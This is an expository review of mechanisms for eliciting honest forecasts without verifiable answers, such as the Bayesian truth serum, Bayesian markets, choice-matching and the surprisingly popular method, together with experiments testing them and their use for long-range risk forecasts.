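| Dangerous | 60% | 42.5% | 0.34 | −0.34 |
| Safe | 20% | 36.1% | −0.59 | 0.24 |

Ines thinks the dangerous world is 75% likely, so she expects an information score of 0.11 if she says "high" and −0.19 if she says "low". Someone with low evidence thinks the dangerous world has a one in three chance, and expects 0.05 for saying "low" and −0.28 for saying "high". Both therefore expect a higher score if they answer honestly.

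The score also gives Ines a stronger reason to do the research than peer prediction did, because the answers of a large group reveal which world it is, while one other person's answer is only a weak clue. If she skips the research, her best reply is to say "low" and predict 40% for "high", which has an expected total of −0.14. If she does the research and reports honestly, her expected total is 0. To cover research that costs her $100, the organiser has to pay about $740 per point, compared with more than $4,200 under peer prediction.

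### Why a minority view is not penalised

A person's own view is evidence about what other people think. Ines therefore expects "high" to be more common than people whose evidence points to "low" expect it to be. Their lower predictions pull down the group's average prediction, so she expects the actual share of "high" answers to exceed it. People whose evidence points to "low" can reason the same way about their own answer. Everyone can therefore expect their own answer to be surprisingly common, although some will be wrong.

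This works however rare the view is. Suppose only 6% of people see high evidence in the dangerous world and 2% in the safe one. Ines then expects 5% of the others to agree with her, and a prize for matching would make her say "low". Under the truth serum she expects a score of 0.13 for saying "high" and −0.01 for saying "low", because the others predict a smaller share of "high" answers than she does.

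### Why the score is close to unique

When everyone is honest, the two parts of a person's score add up to the logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual state of the world, plus a constant that is the same for everyone. *Incentive Compatible Surveys via Posterior Probabilities* (Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues, 2019) proves this result in general. In the dangerous world, for example, people with high evidence score 0.32 in total and people with low evidence score −0.49. The gap of 0.81 equals ln(0.75) − ln(0.33), the difference between the logarithms of the probabilities they gave to the dangerous world. Ines's score therefore ranks her against the others by the probability she gave to the actual state, even though she never reports that probability.

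They then ask what other scores could work for an organiser who knows none of the probabilities. Their main condition is that, when everyone is honest, a person's pay may depend on the probabilities that she and the others gave to the actual state, but not on how they divided the rest among the other states. This is natural if pay is supposed to reflect how much each person knew.

Under this condition, any scheme that makes honesty strictly best has to pay more to people who gave the actual state a higher probability. Suppose Ines gives the dangerous world a higher probability than Omar does, but earns less than he does when it occurs. Honesty can be her best strategy only if she earns more than he does in the safe world. But Omar gives the safe world a higher probability than she does, so he would expect to earn more by copying her than by being honest.

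Cvitanić and colleagues show that, under some further technical conditions, the pay must be logarithmic. They also give an unusual non-logarithmic formula that meets the main condition, so the score is not quite unique. An organiser who wants honest answers but does not need to rank people by what they knew can choose from many more schemes.

The "state of the world" in these results is the distribution of opinion, and a person can predict opinions well without understanding what they are about. Cvitanić and colleagues give the example that the economists who are best at guessing how many colleagues will predict high inflation may not be the best at predicting inflation.

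### Where the premises break

The proof assumes that respondents share a common prior, that people with the same evidence have the same beliefs about others, that there are very many respondents, and that everyone else is honest. In *“Truth serum” mechanisms for survey research* (2019), Prelec adds that respondents must care only about their score.

Suppose everyone else initially thinks the two worlds are equally likely, but Ines is 90% sure that the world is safe. Her high evidence raises the probability she gives to the dangerous world from 10% to 25%. She now expects −0.36 for saying "high" and 0.10 for saying "low", so she has a reason to hide her evidence. Smaller disagreements don't create this incentive. In this example, she stays honest if she initially gives the dangerous world more than about a 29% chance.

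Lehmann notes that an organiser can easily check for a common prior, because people who share both a prior and an answer should make the same prediction. No study had reported this check, and published data sets suggest that respondents often have very different priors.

People with the same opinion can also have different reasons for it. A virologist may believe that the risk is high because of a secret laboratory report that tells her nothing about what others think. When she predicts other people's answers, she still treats both worlds as equally likely and expects 40% of them to say "high". Her expected score is −0.12 for "high" and −0.05 for "low". The truth serum protects an unusual opinion only if the person who holds it expects it to be more common than the others think, so someone whose evidence is truly private can still do better by herding.

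The Bayesian truth serum also requires people who give different answers to make different predictions. *Honesty via Choice-Matching* (Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of gender. People already know roughly how many men and women there are, so their own gender doesn't change their predictions. Both answers then score about zero, and nobody has a reason to be honest. Asking for gender and favourite drink together could fix this if people do not know how the two are related. A well-publicised survey of experts could cause the same problem for a question about risk, because everyone would already know how opinion divides.

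In small groups, the Bayesian truth serum can reward lying more than honesty. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) gives the example of a product that is good with probability 70%. Good products satisfy 80% of buyers and bad ones 10%, so a satisfied buyer expects 76% of the others to be satisfied. In a very large group, she expects an information score of 0.19 if she is honest and −0.24 if she lies. In a group of three, she expects a total score of −0.45 if she is honest and 0.30 if she lies.

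The reversal happens because the organiser has to estimate how common each answer is from a single other buyer. To avoid zeros, the formula sets each share to either one third or two thirds. Even if the other buyer is satisfied, the estimated share of "satisfied" is only two thirds, below the predicted 76%. The group size needed to make honesty the best strategy depends on the respondents' prior, which the organiser doesn't know.

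In a group of any finite size, a prediction of 0% can make scores infinite. Someone who predicts 0% for an answer that another person chooses receives an infinite penalty, as under the logarithmic rule. The zero also makes the geometric mean of the predictions for that answer zero, so people who chose it can score plus infinity. An organiser therefore has to keep predictions away from 0% and 100%, as *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) does when it uses the score to train a language model.

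Finally, others may be dishonest, which does the most damage when respondents don't suspect it. Suppose half of the people with high evidence say "low" because they dislike sounding alarmist, and the group's predictions don't allow for this. "High" is then surprisingly rare in both worlds. If Ines realises this, she expects to score −0.58 for an honest "high" and 0.26 for saying "low". But if everyone knows about the reticence and predicts accordingly, honesty becomes her best strategy again, with an expected score of 0.11 against −0.06 for "low".

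### Equilibria without honesty

If everyone says "low" and predicts that everyone will, all the scores are zero, and in a very large group nobody gains by switching to "high". The two parts of the score always add up to zero across the group, so this uninformative equilibrium gives the same average score as honesty, and it takes no research.

The organiser can increase the reward for honesty by giving the information score more weight. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* restates Prelec's theorem that no equilibrium has a higher average information score than the honest one. In the example, the average is 0.07 when everyone is honest and 0 when everyone says "low". Doubling the weight of the information score gives an honest group a positive average total score and leaves Ines's best strategy unchanged.

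As with peer prediction, a group that swaps the two labels and adjusts its predictions to match earns as much as an honest group. Cvitanić and colleagues show that every *strict* equilibrium, meaning one in which anyone who deviates alone earns less, is either honest or a relabelling of this kind.

### Repairs for small groups

Witkowski and Parkes designed a version, first published in 2012, that works with three or more people and two possible answers. To score Ines, the organiser takes Omar's prediction for "high" and moves it up if she said "high" or down if she said "low". The prediction moves by the largest distance that would stay between 0% and 100% in either direction. If Omar predicted 50%, the result is 100% or 0%. If he predicted one third, the result is two thirds or zero. The organiser treats the result as a forecast of what a third person, Pia, will say, and scores it with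 the Brier rule. Ines's own prediction earns a separate score against Pia's answer.

If Ines had high evidence and also knew Omar's, she would expect Pia to say "high" with probability 56% if Omar's was high and 44% if it was low. Saying "high" gives her the closer forecast in both cases, and under the Brier rule the closer forecast always has the better expected score. She expects to score 0.63 if she is honest and 0.50 if she lies, while someone with low evidence expects 0.67 and 0.58. The logarithmic rule would not work because it does not always favour the closer forecast. The scores run from 0 to 2, so nobody owes money.

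Goran Radanovic and Boi Faltings extended the approach in 2013 to questions with more than two answers, according to Lehmann. Their version requires people who hold a view to expect it to be more common than people who don't hold it do. Cvitanić and colleagues point out that this can fail in a group of four who all know that they are split evenly between two views. Each person knows that only one of the other three shares her view, so she expects it to be in the minority among them.

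Radanovic and Faltings later proposed penalising people who give the same answer but make different predictions. This version does not need a common prior, but it has dishonest equilibria with higher rewards than the honest one.

### Choice-matching

Most respondents would struggle to understand why the truth serum's formula rewards honesty. *Eliciting health beliefs* adds that predicting everyone else's answers is hard for respondents and makes the method less transparent. Choice-matching, designed by Cvitanić and colleagues, is easier to explain. Each respondent's pay is a weighted average of the accuracy score for her own prediction and the average score for predictions by others who chose the same answer. She earns nothing if there is an answer that no other respondent chose.

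If Ines says "high", the second score comes from people who predicted 50%. If she says "low", it comes from people who predicted 33%. She thinks 50% is the better prediction, so she wants to be in the first group. In a large group, the logarithmic rule gives her the same expected scores as peer prediction. The organiser no longer needs to know the probabilities, because the respondents' predictions supply them.

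Groups that all give the same answer earn nothing, which discourages the simplest kind of coordination. Honest people who share a view don't have to make identical predictions, as long as their predictions are closer to each other's than to those of people with a different view. Some respondents can skip the prediction. The method needs at least two more people than there are possible answers.

The Bayesian truth serum can break down if a respondent thinks another group predicts better than her own. Cvitanić and colleagues imagine a survey about occupations, in which a respondent might claim to be a labour economist because labour economists know how many people do each job.

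An organiser can also replace the prediction with another task that separates people with different views. Lehmann suggests pairing a question about the share of energy that will come from nuclear fusion in 2100 with one about whether a company will reach a fusion milestone by 2030. Sceptics about 2100 would want their pay tied to the 2030 forecasts of other sceptics. A question about extinction could be paired with a short-run one in the same way, but this would work only if people who disagree about the distant risk also disagree about the near-term event.

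A 2022 study by Zawojska and Krawczyk, which Lehmann describes, shows how hard it is to find such a pair. They asked people in Warsaw how much they would pay for new solar panels in the city, and how much of 1,000 zloty they would spend on reforestation. Only 54% of participants thought the two amounts would tend to rise together, and 25% thought the opposite. Choice-matching raised the average amount people said they would pay for solar panels, but nobody had to pay it, so the study can't show which answers were more honest. Participants in the choice-matching group also reported understanding the task less well than those given no incentive.

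### Bets on other people's answers

In a *Bayesian market*, respondents bet on other people's answers instead of predicting them. *Bayesian markets to elicit private information* (Baillon, 2017) describes an asset whose value is the share of people who answer "yes" to a question. If half of them say "yes", it pays 50 cents. After a respondent, Ines, answers, the organiser draws a random price between 0 and $1. If she said "yes", she may buy the asset at that price, and if she said "no", she may sell it. The organiser trades with either group only if most people in the other group are also willing to trade.

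Suppose the question is whether the risk is high. People who honestly say "yes" think the asset is worth 50 cents, and people who honestly say "no" think it is worth 33, so trades happen only at prices between 33 and 50 cents. Ines, who said "yes", expects to profit by buying in that range. If she had said "no", she could only have sold the asset for less than she thinks it is worth. When everyone gives the same answer, there are either no buyers or no sellers, so nobody earns anything.

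Earnings are small because most random prices lead to no trade. Honest people earn an average of 1.4 cents for each dollar the asset could pay. If the organiser could guess the right range and drew the price only from there, honest people would earn about 8 cents.

A version for as few as four people bases the value of each person's asset on the answers of three others. Baillon suggests using these markets for opinions about the distant future, such as the long-run effects of climate change. He also shows that they still work when people disagree somewhat about the prior. But the markets assume only two kinds of respondent, which may be wrong if the group mixes experts and laypeople, because two people who say "yes" may then have very different beliefs about the others.

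*Peer betting* is a closely related scheme in which people choose whether to put effort into gathering evidence before they bet. Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, who designed it, report two experiments testing it in *Peer prediction markets to elicit unverifiable information* (2024), both of which Lehmann describes. In one, participants said which of two boxes of coloured marbles they thought was the "true" one. They could first draw marbles from the true box, but each draw required an extra unpaid task. Some participants received a fixed payment, some bet on other people's answers, and some bet on the truth. The group betting on the truth did the most extra tasks, followed by the peer betting group and then the fixed-payment group. More effort led to more accurate answers.

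This is better evidence than most experiments in the field provide. The researchers explained the payments in full and never told participants that honesty was the best strategy, so the effect came from the payment rule itself. But a marble is a simple kind of evidence, and everyone knew the same facts about the boxes beforehand, so the common prior assumption held by design.

The second experiment asked people whether they had broken safety guidance on infectious disease. Peer betting raised the number of violations they reported by 10%, which suggests that some people would otherwise have hidden theirs. It also lowered participants' ratings of how well they understood the task.

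Baillon, Tereick and Wang (2025), in *Follow the money, not the majority*, adapt Bayesian markets to forecast events that will never resolve. According to Lehmann, reports in their experiment were no more truthful under a Bayesian market than under a fixed payment. Lehmann finds this hard to reconcile with the results for peer betting because the two methods are so similar.

*Simple bets to elicit private signals* (Baillon and Xu, 2021) avoids the need for a common prior. For example, a call-centre manager who wants to know whether customers are satisfied asks each of them to bet on whether the employee they spoke to has a higher or lower satisfaction rate than another employee chosen at random. A satisfied customer bets on "higher". The bet reveals her experience because she knows nothing else about either employee. But forecasters who already know that experts consider one risk much greater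 than another would make the same bet whatever their own evidence.

### Why probabilities fit badly

The truth serum compares how many people chose an answer with how many the group expected to choose it, so it needs a short list of distinct answers, but a probability can take any value. Suppose 50 forecasters report whole percentages, and the group predicted a share of 2% for both 7% and 8%. If three people say 7% and one says 8%, the first three get an information score of 1.1 and the fourth gets zero, although their forecasts are almost the same. Each forecaster would also have to predict what share of the others will choose each of about a hundred numbers.

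An organiser could group the answers into ranges. In his slides, Prelec asks how much the temperature will rise by 2100 and offers "less than 2°C", "2–5°C", "5–8°C" and "more than 8°C". Ranges hide important differences between small probabilities. If the lowest range is "less than 1%", someone who believes 0.9% and someone who believes 0.001% give the same answer. They probably also expect different answers from the other forecasters, which breaks the premise that people who give the same answer share the same beliefs.

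Two-answer methods can recover more detail by asking whether the probability is at least 1%, at least 2% and so on. Lehmann calls a hundred such questions "extremely cumbersome" and tiring. Baillon warns that several markets about the same question can affect one another and change people's best strategies. He suggests dividing respondents into groups that each answer a single yes-or-no question. This shows how opinion is distributed across the sample, but not any one person's probability. It also takes far more people than a panel of expert forecasters is likely to have.

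## Experiments on the Bayesian truth serum

The truth serum's formula is hard to explain, so most researchers who test it tell participants that a scoring system will reward truthful answers, but not how the system works. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method". Participants who believe this will answer the same way whatever formula sets their pay, so the experiment tests the assurance and not the payment rule. To test the rule, researchers would have to explain it, or let people learn from their payments without promising that honesty will be rewarded.

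### Promising that honesty pays

Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, measured honesty by asking people which items they recognised from a list that included historical figures, authors and scientific terms. A third of the items were invented. Participants also estimated how many others would recognise each item.

The first experiment had 133 participants and 72 items. The truth-serum group read that an MIT professor had invented a method that rewards honesty, and that the top-scoring third would earn $25 each. In the control group, a randomly chosen third earned $25 each. Some people in both groups also earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise. A second experiment, with 117 students and 60 items, raised the payment per item to 25 cents and showed people their earnings after each answer. The table gives the share of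 invented items that people claimed to recognise.

| Incentives | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20% | 24% |
| Payment per item recognised | 42% | 55% |
| Truth serum | 14% | 13% |
| Both | 14% | 16% |

The truth serum almost cancelled the temptation to exaggerate. In the first experiment, the truth-serum group claimed to recognise 57% of real items, against 58% in the control group, so people were not just saying "no" more often. Some false claims were probably honest mistakes. For example, in the second experiment, 54% of the truth-serum group claimed to recognise "interjunction", an invented term that looks like "interjection".

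Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017), in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, asked 3,854 people on Mechanical Turk to flip a coin five times and paid them a cent for each head they reported. One group read that MIT researchers had developed an algorithm for detecting truth telling, and that the top third would earn a 50-cent bonus. Tails made up 43% of reports in the control group and 47% in the group told about the algorithm. If nobody reported a head as a tail, people misreported about 14% of tails in the control group and 6% in the other. Raising a control group's pay to match the expected bonus did not make it more honest.

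The formula can hardly explain this improvement. As with the question about gender, a person's own answer tells her nothing new about other people's, so the score gives her little reason to be honest. Frank and colleagues concede that the threat of an algorithm that measures honesty may have caused the whole improvement, and that the threat of an angry god might work equally well.

### Confessions and donations

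In 2012 John, Loewenstein and Prelec used the assurance in a survey of American academic psychologists, which Lehmann also reviews. Of the 5,964 people they emailed, 2,155 responded. Because the survey was anonymous, the researchers gave money to charity instead of paying respondents. One group read that the donation would depend on how truthful their answers were, and received a link to Prelec's article. In that group 1.7% admitted falsifying data, compared with 0.6% in the control group. More also admitted stopping data collection early because they had the result they wanted (22.5% against 15.6%) and presenting an unexpected finding as one they had predicted (35% against 27%). Only the last two differences remained statistically significant after a correction for testing ten practices.

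More confessions are a sign of honesty only if nobody confesses falsely. *More is not always better* tests methods other than the truth serum for asking sensitive questions, without relying on that assumption. Its 6,505 participants could cheat at dice games for money and were then asked whether they had. The researchers compared the answers with the amount of cheating they observed or inferred from the laws of chance, a check that isn't available in a survey of misconduct among psychologists.

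Lehmann adds that the survey asked what share of guilty colleagues would admit their misconduct, so its designers expected some people to lie. The truth serum assumes that others are honest, and he concludes that it cannot have rewarded honesty here. That goes slightly too far, because the serum can still reward honesty if respondents allow for the lies and predict what others will admit. It may not do so if the organiser scores admissions against estimates of what people have actually done.

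The truth serum has also brought hypothetical choices closer to real ones. In Weaver and Prelec's last experiment, 114 people voted on whether to give $4 each to the National Endowment for the Arts, an American public agency. When the majority's decision was binding, 44% voted to donate. When the vote was hypothetical, 76% did. Among people who voted hypothetically with the truth serum, 47% did.

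Barrage and Lee (2010) ran a similar test with students, which Lehmann describes. The share in favour was 40% when the vote was real, 81% when it was hypothetical and 66% with the truth serum. Telling students beforehand that people tend to overstate their generosity worked equally well. The assurance affected only women and inexperienced respondents. The two studies may not conflict, because Weaver and Prelec averaged fewer than 30 people per group and could have missed a remaining gap of 20 points.

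Weaver and Prelec's scores for this vote show that the formula had little to do with the result. In the truth-serum group, a vote to donate scored 0.35 and a vote against scored −0.10, so the higher-scoring answer was the one that the assurance had made less common. Nobody could have reacted to these scores, since each person voted only once.

The assurance seems to do less when people have no reason to distort their answers. Lehmann reports that Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic (2022) found no effect on answers about health, well-being and knowledge of languages. People tended to keep an answer that the researchers had selected in advance, and the assurance slightly reduced this tendency. Schoenegger (2023) found that it changed responses to four of seven philosophical questions, but a follow-up by Schoenegger and Verheyen, which appeared in print first, found no effect. The follow-up used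 different questions, so it is unclear why the results differed. Lehmann concludes overall that the assurance reliably makes reports more accurate and that researchers have tested it far more thoroughly than the truth serum itself.

### Payments without a promise

Weaver and Prelec's third experiment comes closest to testing the payments alone. They told 27 people only that their earnings would depend on their own responses and those of earlier participants, and never asked them to be honest. Participants saw what they had earned after each of the 60 items, and they claimed to recognise fewer invented items as the survey went on. Over the whole survey they claimed to recognise 19% of the invented items, compared with 24% for the second experiment's control group and 13% for its truth-serum group. For the last 15 items their rate was the lowest of the three, though significantly lower only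 than the control group's.

People can therefore learn from their payments that false claims lose money. But the researchers used a fixed list of payments from the second experiment, whose participants had already received the assurance. The 27 people did not affect the scores or predict anyone's answers. The experiment does not show that a group would become honest if its own answers determined the scores.

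Frank and colleagues tested whether displaying the scores beside the possible answers affected honesty. About 3,000 people rolled a die five times and earned more for reporting higher numbers. The truth-serum groups with and without live scores were both more honest than the control group. Live scores made no significant difference to the individual rolls people reported, although their five-roll totals came somewhat closer to what honest reporting would produce.

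Live scores had a clearer effect when people chose their own pay, between 10 cents and $1, for a quiz on state capitals. More people asked for 80 cents and fewer for $1. Frank and colleagues take this as a sign of better information, but the pay question had no correct answer to check against. People who can see which answer currently scores best have a reason to pick it whatever they think, so the new peak at 80 cents may just come from people following the scores. Forecasters who could see a running score for each probability would be tempted in the same way.

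### Expert forecasts of energy prices

Researchers have rarely used the truth serum for long-range forecasts. In *Long-term forecasts for energy commodities price* (2019), Zhou and colleagues used it to collect experts' forecasts of oil and gas prices, and checked the quality of the panel with short-term forecasts. Lehmann objects that they called the short-term forecasts accurate without measuring the errors or comparing them with any benchmark. The experts had also watched three videos about possible futures, which may have influenced their answers. *Projected prevalence of car-sharing in four Asian-Pacific countries in 2030* (2017), by the same team, also used the truth serum to survey experts. More knowledgeable experts were more optimistic about 2030, but nobody can check their forecasts yet.

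The energy study asked each expert to choose one of seven ranges for the price change since 2015. According to Lehmann, experts who expected oil prices in Australia to rise by 11–25%, or by 51% or more, received a high positive score, while those who chose the range in between, 26–50%, received a negative score. Lehmann says this makes no sense, since a forecast cannot be worse than both a lower one and a higher one. A footnote in his review lists narrower ranges, so the exact boundaries are uncertain.

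The formula ignores the order of the ranges and compares only the share of people who chose each range with the share the group predicted. When a panel of 20 predicts that 10% will choose the middle range, that range scores −0.69 if one expert chooses it and 0.41 if three do, so two people's choices can change the score from negative to positive.

Disagreement about what others will say can also distort the scores. The formula uses the geometric mean of the predictions. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* points out that this mean falls when predictions are spread out. Suppose half of the experts predict that 1% will choose the top range and the other half predict 20%. The ordinary average is 10.5%, but the geometric mean is 4.5%. If 10% of the experts then choose the top range, it scores 0.80, even though 10% is slightly below the average prediction. Experts may well disagree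 most about how many colleagues hold extreme views, which would help explain the high score for a rise of 51% or more.

Lehmann infers that the truth serum's premises failed, reasoning that its scores would otherwise behave like the logarithmic rule and have a single peak. The premises probably did fail, but the scores could have two peaks even if the premises held. Suppose the experts know that opinion will either cluster in the middle or split into two camps. Those with extreme views will think a split more likely than those in the middle will. If opinion splits, both camps will have given more probability to what happened than the experts in the middle did, and will score higher than them, whether or not their forecasts of the oil price were better.

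### Whether the promise is true

Weaver and Prelec told participants that "people who tell the truth score higher overall", and this turned out to be correct in their truth-serum groups. In the first experiment, claiming to recognise an invented item scored −0.99 on average and denying it scored 0.34. But they also calculated scores for the group that earned 10 cents per item and had heard nothing about the truth serum. In that group, claiming to recognise an invented item scored 0.23 and denying it scored 0.08, so paying them by the formula would have rewarded exaggeration.

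The promise is therefore partly self-fulfilling. If most people believe it, they answer honestly, which makes it true. Lehmann calls it potentially deceptive because the researchers cannot know in advance that everyone will be honest or that the other premises hold. Weaver and Prelec object to a similar technique, the "bogus pipeline", in which researchers attach people to a machine and falsely say that it detects lies. Their own promise is easier to defend because they did pay people by the formula and had a theorem behind the claim, but they left out the conditions the theorem depends on.

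A more accurate wording would be that honest answers should score better on average *if most others are honest too*. This might weaken the effect, because it invites people to wonder whether others are honest. Weaver and Prelec think that explaining the formula could do more harm than good, by confusing people or encouraging them to game it. Lehmann replies that a payment rule that nobody understands cannot influence anyone's behaviour. Even researchers can get the rule wrong. *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025), which used the truth serum in an experiment, says in its appendix that an answer scores well if its predicted frequency is higher than its actual frequency, when in fact the actual frequency must be higher.

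Lehmann also worries that people who discover that the promise is not quite true will stop trusting researchers' instructions. *Deception about study purpose does not affect participant behavior* offers limited reassurance. It reports two experiments, with 927 and 1,209 people, that tested whether a false account of a study's purpose changes how honestly people report coin flips and die rolls. A false promise about pay is different because it misleads participants about what will earn them money. The risk is also greater with expert forecasters, who are few, may take part repeatedly and can read Prelec's article.

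### Candour and effort

These experiments mostly concern answers that people already have, such as how a coin landed or whether they have falsified data. The assurance helps when they are tempted to give a different answer. Forecasts of extinction probably suffer more from a lack of effort than from dishonesty. If so, the result for questions on health and well-being suggests that the assurance would change little. It might still help forecasters who keep their estimates low to avoid sounding alarmist.

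There is some evidence that the assurance makes people more careful. In Weaver and Prelec's first experiment, the truth-serum group spent an average of 7 minutes 23 seconds on the questionnaire, 55 seconds longer than the others. Lehmann describes a 2011 study by Shaw and colleagues in which laypeople judged the quality of content. Those who received the assurance were more accurate than those whom the researchers scored against the correct answers. But in Frank and colleagues' pricing experiment, the truth serum did not improve performance on the quiz.

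Spending an extra minute on a questionnaire takes much less effort than the days of reading that a forecast of extinction requires. Participants in the reciprocal scoring trial received a similar assurance, so the peer betting experiment with coloured marbles is a better model for studying effort. A similar test of the truth serum would explain the payments, let forecasters decide how much research to do, and use questions with known answers to see whether the research improved their forecasts.

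## The surprisingly popular method

The truth serum asks each respondent for an answer and a prediction of other people's answers. An organiser can also use these replies to decide which answer to believe. The *surprisingly popular method* picks the answer that more people give than the group predicted on average. It is not a payment scheme, and it works the same way whether respondents earn a bonus, a flat fee or nothing.

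Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, introduce the method by asking whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people remember Philadelphia as a large historic city and say yes. A minority know that the capital is Harrisburg and that most people get this wrong. In figures that Prelec presented in 2019, 67% of respondents said yes, but the group had predicted that 77% would. "No" was therefore more common than expected, so the method chooses it. The method does not always choose the minority's answer. Asked whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, 64% correctly said yes and the group had predicted 59%, so the method chose yes.

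### A minority that is right

In this example, the dangerous and safe worlds are again equally likely, but 40% of people have high evidence in the dangerous world and 10% do in the safe one. Everyone answers "high" or "low" according to their evidence.

Someone with high evidence gives the dangerous world an 80% chance, so she predicts that 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% = 34% of people will say "high". Someone with low evidence gives the dangerous world a 40% chance and predicts 22%. If the world is dangerous, the average prediction is 0.4 × 34% + 0.6 × 22% = 27%, but 40% of people say "high", so the method picks "high" even though 60% say "low". If the world is safe, the average prediction is 23% and only 10% say "high", so the method picks "low".

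This works because nobody knows for certain which world is real. Every prediction is a weighted average of 10% and 40%, so it falls between them, while the actual share is one or the other. The right answer is therefore always the one whose share the group underestimated.

Votes and confidence are not enough to find the right answer. In the dangerous world, weighting each vote by the voter's confidence gives "high" 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 and "low" 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the wrong answer wins. Choosing the answer with the more confident supporters gives "high" in both worlds. Prelec and colleagues prove that no formula based only on votes and confidence can always find the right answer. They construct two questions on which two thirds of people say yes with 67% confidence and the rest say no with 83% confidence. The right answer is no to the first question and yes to the second. The group's responses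 differ only in its predictions, which are that 81% will say yes to the first question and 42% to the second.

### What the proof assumes

The proof covers questions with two possible answers. Like the proof for the truth serum, it assumes a common prior and an unlimited number of respondents. It also assumes that respondents know how common each kind of evidence would be if each answer were true, that their pieces of evidence are independent of one another given the true answer, and that they draw the correct conclusions from their evidence. At least some respondents must get the answer wrong.

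*Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) points out that the method also requires respondents to be honest. On the Columbia question, the 36% who said no could have made "no" surprisingly popular by each predicting 15 more percentage points of yes votes than they expected, which would have raised the average prediction above 64%. Prelec and colleagues suggest using the truth serum to pay respondents when a topic is controversial enough to tempt people to do this.

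With more than two answers, several can be more common than predicted, so the organiser needs to know what share the supporters of each answer predicted for each of the others. In the example with two worlds, people who say "high" expect 66% to say "low", and people who say "low" expect 22% to say "high". The formula multiplies the 40% share for "high" by 1 + 66/22, which gives 1.6, and the 60% share for "low" by 1 + 22/66, which gives 0.8. This two-to-one ratio matches the probabilities of 80% and 40% that the two groups gave to the dangerous world. The formula therefore picks the answer of the people who were closest to the truth, provided that the supporters of each answer think it more likely than anyone else does.

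Even a perfect crowd finds only the answer that best fits its evidence, and the evidence may be misleading. For questions about the future, Prelec and colleagues therefore recommend asking what is more likely "given current evidence".

### Capitals, skin lesions and paintings

Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 items with known answers. They asked students and other volunteers about state capitals, people on Mechanical Turk about general knowledge, and 25 dermatologists whether photographs of skin lesions showed cancer. Art professionals and students judged whether 20th-century artworks were worth more than $30,000.

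The method made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the items for which respondents also gave their confidence, it made 36% fewer errors than the majority and 24% fewer than a confidence-weighted vote. It also made 22% fewer errors than choosing the answer whose supporters were most confident, but that difference could be due to chance.

The method reduced errors by 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge. In the general knowledge study, respondents usually predicted a split between 40% and 60%, which left the method little room to overrule a majority.

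The art study shows that the method can correct a bias that voters share. Professionals know that expensive works are rare, so each leans towards a low price. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of correctly placing it above $30,000, but the majority was right only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular method in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a verdict of "expensive" from 50% to about 25%.

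These questions probably make the method's advantage look larger than it would usually be. The researchers chose the general knowledge items so that the majority would be wrong about half the time, and every item on state capitals named the state's largest city, which encourages the mistake people make about Philadelphia. A random set of questions would have fewer wrong majorities to correct. In the researchers' simulations, the majority was right 86% of the time, and a study with 50 questions and 30 respondents showed a significant advantage for the new method only about 40% of the time.

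### Football, elections and basketball

Forecasts are a harder test of the method because nobody knows the answer in advance. In 2018, Lee, Danileiko and Vi tried it on all 256 games of an American football season, using people who called themselves extremely knowledgeable. They first reported 174 correct predictions, slightly more than the same people's majority vote. Their *Corrigendum for “Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method”* fixed a coding error and lowered the figure to 170, slightly fewer than the majority vote.

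One of their games shows how fragile the method can be. 22% of respondents expected the Cleveland Browns to beat the Pittsburgh Steelers, but the group had predicted that 20% would, so the method chose the Browns, who lost. The group had at most a few dozen members, so one fewer vote for the Browns would have reversed the choice.

Rutchick, Ross and colleagues published plans for three further studies before running them, and reported the results in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (2020). The table gives the share of correct predictions, and the same figure for a statistical model from the website FiveThirtyEight.

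| Events | Respondents | Majority | Surprisingly popular | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 216 football games | All students | 54% | 51% | 62% |
| 216 football games | Top fifth on a football quiz | 59% | 60% | 62% |
| 110 American election races | Everyone | 79% | 80% | 86% |
| 110 American election races | Self-described experts | 77% | 72% | 86% |
| 110 American election races | Best scorers on a politics quiz | 80% | 83% | 86% |
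| 465 basketball games | Mostly keen followers of the sport | 66% | 67% | 68% |

The surprisingly popular method beat the majority in all three groups whose knowledge was tested or evident, but by only 2.5 football games, 3.5 races and 6.5 basketball games, counting ties as half. Rutchick and colleagues call their findings inconclusive. The method did not work as well with people who called themselves experts as with people who passed a quiz.

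A variant uses probabilities instead of votes, and answers yes if the average probability is higher than people predicted. Wilkening, Martinie and Howe (2022), in *Hidden Experts in the Crowd*, designed it to give more weight to better-informed people, which the original does not always do. It outperformed the original on 500 problems, but these appear to have been true-or-false statements from school science, which are more like questions about state capitals than forecasts.

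### Why averages count shared evidence too often

People who forecast extinction usually give probabilities, which an organiser has to combine. Palley (2016), in *Eliciting and Aggregating Forecasts When Information is Shared*, explains that a simple average is ideal if everyone uses independent sources of equal quality. If they share a source, the average counts it once for each person who used it.

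The earlier example of pandemic deaths shows how predictions about others can help. The 50 honest forecasters gave equal weight to a public estimate of 100 million and private research pointing to 500 million, so their average forecast was 300 million. Each could also predict the average of the others' forecasts. Each forecaster would expect the others' research to agree with her own best estimate, and would expect them to forecast halfway between that and the public figure. These predictions would average 200 million.

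The gap between 300 and 200 million exists only because the forecasters know things that they do not expect others to know. *Minimal pivoting*, which *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* (Palley and Soll, 2019) introduced, adds this gap to the average forecast:

300 + (300 − 200) = 400 million.

This raises the weight on private research from a half to three quarters. The combined forecast's typical error falls from 50% of the public estimate's error to 27%. Adding the gap twice would give 500 million and cut the error to 14%, about the lowest possible. But the right multiple depends on how much weight forecasters put on their private research, which the organiser does not know. In this model, adding the gap once always corrects too little, so it is the cautious choice. Rilling (2024) proposes a stronger correction in *Neutral Pivoting*.

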